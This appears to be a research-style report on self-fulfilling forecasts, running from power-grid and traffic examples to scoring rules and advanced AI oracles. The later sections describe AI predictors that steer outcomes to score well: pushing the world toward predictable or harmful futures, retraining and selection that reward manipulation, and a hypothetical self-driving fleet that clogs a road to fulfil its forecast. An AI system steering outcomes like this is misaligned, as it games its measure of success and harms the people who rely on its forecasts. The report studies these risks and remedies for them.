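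Even when forecasts are private and actions are precise, the forecaster can gain by influencing the choice, as in the earlier example of Routes A and B. The example comes from Othman and Sandholm (2010), and Hudson retells it with the logarithmic rule. On a grid, the routes could be two measures for keeping the peak below a limit, where measure 1 has a 50% chance of success and measure 2 has a 25% chance. If the forecaster falsely gives measure 1 a 20% chance, the operator takes measure 2, and the forecaster's expected score rises from −0.69 to −0.56 (in natural logarithms).

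Othman and Sandholm studied a single forecaster advising an operator who always takes the action that looks best. They proved that no scoring rule treating all outcomes alike makes honest forecasting the best strategy in every case.

The operator can get around this result by choosing at random. For example, it might take the better-looking measure with 95% probability and the other with 5%, then divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the measure it took. A score for the rarer measure is then multiplied by 20, which offsets its rarity. The forecaster's expected score is the sum of the expected scores for both measures, so the forecaster can't gain by changing the choice. Hudson objects that people may be unable to commit to taking a terrible action because of a random draw, and that very small probabilities would require a huge amount of data.

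*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* avoids the need for the operator to choose at random by scoring forecasts of something that can be observed whatever the operator decides. On a grid, this might be demand from households that never receive alerts. The forecaster then has no stake in the decision, but the operator has to work out how demand from those households relates to everyone else's.

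Alternatively, the operator can let the expert choose the action and pay the expert in proportion to the value of the outcome, as Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2020. The operator must then put a value on every possible outcome. This is easier for a grid than for most decisions because many of the costs are in dollars, but the operator would still have to put a dollar value on a blackout.

### Scoring predictors against each other

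Hudson avoids the impossibility result by using at least two predictors and paying each for being more accurate than the others. Predictor i's score is

s(pᵢ, y) − the average of s(pⱼ, y) over the other predictors

where s is an ordinary proper scoring rule, pᵢ is the predictor's forecast for the action taken and y is the outcome. The scores always add up to zero. If a predictor steers the operator toward an action with a more predictable outcome, everybody's ordinary score rises by the same amount and the subtraction cancels the gain. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* notes that the gain from making the world less predictable cancels in the same way.

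The operator also needs a rule for handling disagreement. In Hudson's main version, it believes the most favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. With the two measures above, lying no longer pays:

- If one predictor gives measure 1 a 20% chance while the other honestly gives it 50%, the operator still takes measure 1. The liar's expected score is −0.22 and the honest predictor's is +0.22.
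- If both say 20%, the operator takes measure 2 and both expect a score of zero. Either one could then report 50% for measure 1, get the operator to take it and expect to win 0.22.
- If one exaggerates the chance for measure 2 to 60%, the operator takes it, and the liar expects to lose 0.25 to an honest rival.

Hudson proves that this holds for two or more predictors. In every equilibrium, the operator takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, and every predictor is honest about that action. Predictors gain nothing by lying about the other actions, but they aren't strictly rewarded for honesty about them either. Hudson also proves that any scoring rule that achieves this while treating all actions, outcomes and predictors alike must be zero-sum, so these incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

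The operator can choose among many actions without requesting a separate forecast for each. It can split the actions into two groups, ask what would follow from choosing within each group, keep the better group, and repeat until one action is left. With 1,000 possible actions, this takes about ten comparisons.

Zero-sum scoring can also help with a single published forecast. Suppose households in the transformer example respond to the average of two predictors' forecasts. Under the quadratic rule, the variance of the outcome adds the same amount to both predictors' losses, so it cancels out of a zero-sum score. With this straight-line response, each predictor does best by reporting the correct 28.6%, whatever the other reports. If they received separate scores, as in the prediction market, both would report 22.7%.

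Hudson tested zero-sum training on an invented problem with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A random neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker favoured the actions that looked best. The training deliberately let predictors learn from their influence on the choice. Without competition, the predictor became very accurate about the actions taken, but its accuracy across all eight actions dropped sharply after an early rise, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all eight actions and the decision maker's results both kept improving.

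In a second experiment, Hudson started with a predictor that had already learned to steer. Training it against an identical copy of itself reduced the steering about as much as removing its influence from the training. Training on two different predictions from the same network worked faster and reduced the steering further. The results changed little when Hudson used the quadratic rule or more than two predictors. The experiments show that the method can work in training, but they used an artificial decision maker and a steering incentive that Hudson built in.

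### Collusion and unequal knowledge

The predictors' combined score is always zero, so they can't raise or lower it by colluding. Two firms that both own batteries could agree to give the same false forecast and profit from the resulting prices without losing points. Either firm could win points by breaking the agreement, so the scoring deters collusion only if those points are worth more than the firm's share of the profit.

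Unequal knowledge is a more basic weakness, because Hudson's proofs assume that all predictors know the same probabilities. Suppose both predictors know that measure 1 has a 50% chance of success. One also knows that measure 2 has a 45% chance, while the other believes it has 30%. If both report what they believe, the operator takes measure 1 and neither wins. But if the better-informed predictor says 51% for measure 2, the operator takes that measure instead, although it is less likely to succeed. The better-informed predictor's forecast is then off by 6 percentage points and its rival's by 15, so under the quadratic rule its better knowledge of measure 2 gives it an expected gain of 0.15² − 0.06², or about 0.02.

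Hudson leaves the theory for forecasters with unequal knowledge to future work and suggests taking two predictions from the same AI model, so that both draw on nearly the same information. In the experiments, training reduced steering even though the network's two predictions differed somewhat. Competing companies are a harder case because a firm that controls many car chargers knows much more about how they will respond to an alert than a rival that sees only total demand.

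*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) extends the approach to choosing which outcomes to forecast. An operator who asks only about tomorrow's peak, for example, might not learn that an alert will push demand into the following day. In the paper's method, one predictor proposes a set of outcomes and a second may divide it more finely. The scoring favours a simple set, but if the finer one changes the operator's decision, the first predictor loses more than it could gain by proposing a simpler set. The paper proves that no scoring rule can reliably give a single predictor a strict incentive to choose the right set, but that such an incentive is possible with two predictors who share the same beliefs.

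Hudson and colleagues tested this by training a model to reveal as few pixels as possible of a handwritten digit. It learned to show 34.9 of the 784 pixels on average, from which a second network identified more than 98.5% of the digits. They also trained eight language models to choose software tests that would help a judge compare two programs. Six models learned to choose fewer tests, and the judge's accuracy stayed roughly the same for most of the eight. The results are promising for selecting information, but neither task involved a forecast that could change the outcome.

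### What an operator could use for a peak forecast

Training on observed outcomes is the most practical starting point for a day-ahead peak forecast. It needs no hidden forecasts or second predictor, and it suits cases where the response to a forecast pushes the outcome away from it, but exactly one forecast would still prove correct. It would fail in the earlier case where either of two hours could become the peak, because there may be no correct forecast.

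The operator also has to avoid rewarding steering when it chooses between models, and it can borrow a method from zero-sum scoring with little extra effort. It could run two models every day, publish one of their forecasts at random and score both against the same outcome. In the transformer example, the steering model beats the honest one by about 0.01 if the utility runs them in different months. If the utility compared them on the same days, the honest model would win by about 0.026 when its own forecast was published and by about 0.010 when the steering model's was.

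Hiding forecasts is reasonable on ordinary days, mainly to measure how much customers respond to them. Forecasts of what would happen with and without an alert would help an operator decide whether to send one. The operator could safely make that choice at random when supply is plentiful, but shouldn't when the wrong choice could cause a blackout. Paying rival firms under a zero-sum rule looks harder, because they have different information and may earn far more from electricity prices than from their scores.

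Some users want a forecast to change the outcome. Fybish and Susnjak give the case of predicting that a patient may develop a disease so that doctors can prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* also notes that people want warnings about risks to prove false. A forecast meant to flatten a peak should therefore be judged by its effect as well as its accuracy. In the peak-demand example, publishing 88 gigawatts instead of the correct 85 lowers the peak by 1.8 gigawatts, to 83.2, but makes the forecast wrong by 4.8.

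An operator could score forecasts on both accuracy and peak reduction, but this would reward the forecaster for exaggerating. If each gigawatt off the peak counted as much as 10 units of squared error, the highest-scoring forecast would be about 86.2 gigawatts and the actual peak would be 84.3. Customers who noticed the exaggeration might start discounting the forecasts. It seems better to publish the most accurate forecast and openly ask or pay customers for any further reduction, as Britain's Demand Flexibility Service did. The operator can then judge the forecast by its error, and the whole programme by how much lower the peak is than on comparable days with neither a published forecast nor a request.

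## What carries over to advanced AI predictors

Some AI safety researchers have proposed that developers limit very capable AI systems to making predictions. Such a system, called an oracle, couldn't trade, run a power station or carry out a plan of its own. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues suggest in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that large language models, which learn by predicting text, may be such predictors. They think carefully questioning these models is the safest known way to get them to do work at or slightly above human level. For example, an operator could describe a research project that has just begun and ask the model to predict the project's results after a year.

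One objection to oracle AI is that people act on its answers, so a widely followed prediction can affect events. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, imagine a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. Either forecast would come true, so the oracle's design has to determine which one it gives. To make it give the one that is better for people, the designers would have to specify what is good for people, which is the problem they hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

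Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about how a general prediction machine would arrive at one such forecast. A mathematician in the story explains that a learning algorithm may never settle on one and could keep cycling between forecasts, as repeated retraining does on the steeper holiday road.

Hubinger and colleagues worry more about a predictor that looks for the forecast with the most certain consequences. Suppose that forecasts of a 70% and a 10% chance of a rise would each be correct if published, but that the pessimistic one would have the more certain outcome because panic spreads more reliably than optimism. Under the quadratic rule, the optimistic forecast has an expected loss of 0.21 and the pessimistic one 0.09, so a predictor that minimised this loss would choose the pessimistic one and set off the sell-off. Hubinger and colleagues extend the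 argument to human extinction, because a world without living people would be easier to predict.

This is the incentive from the scoring theorems, applied to a predictor with far more influence. It matters only if the predictor takes its own influence into account. Rubi and Johannes call a predictor "consequence-blind" if it doesn't, and they think a fully consequence-blind oracle is unlikely to arise by default.

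### How a predictor could come to steer

Hudson lists four ways a system could come to exploit its influence even if nobody trained it to: search, generalisation from historical data, training without gradients, and selection.

A system searches if it considers several forecasts, estimates how each would score and gives the best one. Engineers could build this in, or a large model could learn to do it internally. A milder version requires only a tendency to make forecasts consistent. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a predictor that has learned that a certain machine's forecasts always come true, but need not have learned that it is that machine. It predicts what would happen if the machine published a forecast, changes the forecast to match, and repeats this until the two agree. The process resembles repeated retraining, but happens within a single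 computation. The result would be harmless in the holiday road example, but less so in a case like the bank run, where the outcome depends on the starting point.

The usual reply to such worries is that ordinary supervised training creates no incentive to steer, because the model learns to match past outcomes that its own forecasts didn't affect. A model that ignores its influence and one that accounts for it can therefore fit the training data equally well. Hubinger and colleagues accept this but point out that training doesn't discourage accounting for influence either, because the data contain no case in which the model's forecast should have changed the outcome and failed to. The data probably do contain people and earlier AI systems reasoning about the effects of their own forecasts, which a model could learn to copy. How the model behaves once people follow its forecasts depends on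 how it generalises.

A similar exchange appears in the discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*. One side says that real predictors just fit a model to past observations and extrapolate. The other says that the best-fitting model may be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their results, because such systems cope with a wider range of problems. Neither side cites an experiment. The first view seems strongest for a model that developers train once on old data and then leave alone. Oesterheld and colleagues also think such a model may never learn to account for its influence.

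The reply is weaker for models that developers keep updating, because newer data include outcomes that earlier versions influenced. Suppose that cities ask an AI system which of two charging plugs will become standard locally. Plug A wins in 95% of the cities that are told A, and plug B wins in every city that is told B. Each new version of the system gives each answer as often as that plug won in the latest data. If the first version answers A half the time, A wins in 47.5% of cities, so the next version answers A 47.5% of the time. After 14 updates, A's share of the answers has about halved, and eventually the system always answers B. Retraining favours the forecast that fulfils itself more reliably, even though nobody rewarded the system for influencing anyone.

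Hudson's third possibility, training without gradients, is the most speculative, because developers train today's leading models with gradients. It matters because evolutionary search, for instance, uses only the total score, so it can't separate accurate prediction from influence on the outcome. But training with gradients doesn't guarantee safety, since reinforcement learning also uses them and can reward a model for steering outcomes.

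Selection is the easiest of the four to imagine on a grid or a road. One example is the utility that kept whichever model had the lowest error in live use. Competition between firms could also favour steering if customers move to the forecaster with the best record, even if every firm trains its models carefully.

### Experiments on selection

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested selection directly in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in data caused by a learning system's own outputs. They built two small tests in which a system could improve its later results by accepting slightly worse results now, then checked which training methods led it to do so.

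In one test, the system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the total squared error. Forecasting zero for both minimizes the expected loss in the current round. But if the system forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current round's expected loss and removes the first number's variance in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a system that did this every round would cut its average loss from 2 to about 1.25.

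The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a system plays against its own previous move. The table shows its reward in each round.

| Previous move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's reward by 1. The researchers set the system to maximize only the current reward, so it should defect.

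With ordinary training, the systems almost never sacrificed current results for later ones. This changed when the researchers added population-based training, in which many copies learn at once and the software regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The systems then often forecast more than 0.5 in the prediction test and cooperated in the game, especially in large populations with frequent replacement.

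Selection had this effect even when the software used only one round's reward. A system that cooperated in that round had probably cooperated in the previous round, so its reward was usually 0 instead of −0.5, and the software copied it.

Q-learning, a simple learning method, sometimes failed even without any selection. In three of five runs, it cooperated 80–90% of the time although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated in rounds that followed cooperation, when rewards were higher. The charging models that learned that high prices raise demand made a similar mistake.

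Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy, context swapping, which moves each system to a different copy of the environment at every step, so a system that makes the next round easier helps a competitor instead of itself. Context swapping reduced the behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

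It did not work well in their third experiment, which simulated a news service. In the simulation, showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. With population-based training, the recommender's accuracy improved faster, but readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers also changed faster. A single type of reader usually dominated after a few hundred steps. Selection increased these changes only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, and reduced them among less accurate ones.

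The learners were tiny, and the researchers designed every environment to allow steering, so the experiments can't show how common the problem is in practice. They do show that developers can introduce it just by changing how they choose between models, without changing the score.

### What researchers have tested on language models

One of the researchers behind these experiments later suggested running the prisoner's dilemma test on language models, in *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*. The post reports no results and explains why any results would be hard to interpret. The test was designed for learning methods, and a finished language model first has to be given a goal. If the goal is given in a prompt, the result may depend on the wording. Retraining the model on the game with short-sighted rewards would be more direct, but the model might still cooperate because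 it imitates cooperative people in its training text. It might also recognise the test, since the original paper is probably in that text.

To allow for its own influence, a predictor has to anticipate roughly what it will forecast, and there is better evidence on this related ability. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that language models predict their own behaviour only moderately well. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour averaged 0.04 when a model was given only an abstract description of a test, 0.19 with a record of its own past behaviour and 0.24 with the exact questions. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, did better with the same records, at 0.28.

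Models did not forecast events in these tests, so the results provide little evidence about steering itself. But they suggest that a model's advantage would come from records of its past forecasts rather than special insight into itself. An auditor with the same records could learn at least as much.

### AI forecasters in 2026

On at least one major benchmark, AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often concern one-off events. In preliminary results, 17 AI entries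 ranked above the superforecasters on questions generated from data such as economic series.

The comparison uses superforecasts from 2024, which the institute adjusts statistically. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch objects that today's systems answer completely different questions. The objection is fair, although Hatch's firm, Good Judgment, sells human forecasts. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

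AI has placed slightly lower in other contests. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 cup on the forecasting site Metaculus, but only 33rd of the 54 entrants who answered most of the questions. That model was already well behind the best models by then.

Some people are already betting money on AI forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander reports meeting one founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and another who said theirs was beating the stock market by 25%. Founders whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it at a conference, so these stories don't show what a typical system earns.

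Automated systems that aren't usually called oracles also act on forecasts. Navigation apps predict travel times and rank routes, and British electricity retailers decide when customers' cars charge. *Agentic Digital Twins* (Burr, Enzer and colleagues, 2026) classifies computer models that stay connected to the physical systems they describe, from passive tools to models that actively steer those systems. It uses traffic navigation as its main illustration and counts active steering among the types that exist or are emerging. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how much any of these systems changes traffic.

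### Where grids and roads are a good guide

As with a travel-time service, the feedback loop around an AI predictor would be stronger the more people followed its forecasts. Suppose that if everyone followed the forecast, the outcome would fall by 2 units for each unit added to it. With 40% of people following, the slope is −0.8 and the forecasts settle after repeated retraining, but with 60% it is −1.2 and they swing further each time. A system could therefore be stable through years of testing and become unstable only once enough people followed it.

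A popular predictor also makes people act alike. If 1,000 factories ask the same AI system for the cheapest hour to run and all get the same answer, they will crowd into that hour, like the batteries that follow a posted price. Using different brands won't prevent this if the products run on the same model or copy the same source. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that AI forecasters can look as good as the human crowd by copying market prices.

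If such systems also trade, their copying feeds back into the price, and the market corrects less of the human traders' error. Suppose the price is the money-weighted average of traders' estimates, and AI systems control half the money. Human traders overestimate a probability by 10 percentage points. If the AI systems rely only on their own evidence, which is correct, the price is 5 points too high. If they give the market price a weight of 80% and their own evidence 20%, it is 8.3 points too high.

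Delays are likely to cause trouble too, and they could be much longer than on a road. Suppose a country is short of 10,000 nurses, and an AI adviser's forecast of the shortage persuades 5,000 extra students a year to start a four-year nursing course. If the adviser counts only nurses already working, it will repeat the forecast each year until the first group graduates. By then, 20,000 extra students will have started training, twice as many as the country needs.

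A forecast can also be stable and harmful, as with the bank whose charges led to a 25% default rate. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital models that estimate a patient's risk of death. A high estimate can lead doctors to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient then dies as predicted. A model retrained on those records will look accurate, and the records won't show which patients could have survived with treatment.

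### Where the comparison breaks down

A travel-time forecast is one number, but people ask AI systems open-ended questions with a huge range of possible answers. The scoring theorems rule out a perfect fix once there are three outcomes. A written forecast can also influence people through its wording, its explanations and what it leaves out. Hubinger and colleagues point out that people won't carry out a plan if the forecast looks terrible. This is a limited safeguard, because a predictor that searches for forecasts that come true would favour predictable futures that look good to the reader, and people are poor judges of complicated futures far ahead. A bad-looking forecast also doesn't always stop people, since somebody who expects others to sell their shares is better off selling too.

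The response to a forecast is also much harder to learn. A traffic service can vary its forecasts over thousands of similar mornings, but a government deciding whether to build a reactor asks the question once. It is therefore hard for the operator to find a forecast that will come true, and just as hard for selection to produce a trick that works on one particular question. Selection could still favour a general habit, such as understating risks that grow when people worry about them. Even a small gain from such a habit would show up if a company scored its models on many thousands of live questions.

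Today's traffic models have no close equivalent to predictors that reason about forecasts, including one another's. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask an oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if people will see the other's forecast but not its own. The same could happen with the peak-demand forecast from the previous section. A single oracle trained on hidden forecasts would predict 88 gigawatts, but two such oracles would each predict the response to the other's forecast. Their forecasts would be consistent only if both were 85, the fixed point. Hiding forecasts in training would therefore no longer stop the oracles from reaching a fixed point. That is useful here, but it could be dangerous if there were several fixed points and some were much worse than others.

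A system that forecasts and also trades, dispatches power or routes cars has more ways to gain than an oracle does. For example, Krueger and colleagues mention that it could profit by publicly predicting that something it owns will rise in value. Automated systems have already reacted to one another at speed in markets. Rubi and Johannes cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, as a case of existing systems producing a self-fulfilling prophecy, although people still disagree about its causes.

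Such a system can also make its forecast come true by acting. Suppose a company runs a large fleet of self-driving cars and publishes travel times. It predicts 23 minutes for a road that takes 20 minutes when empty, but traffic is light and the trip takes only 21. By the planners' formula from the start of the report, the road is about three quarters full. If the company sent enough of its own cars to fill it, the forecast would be exactly right, and every other driver's trip would take two minutes longer.
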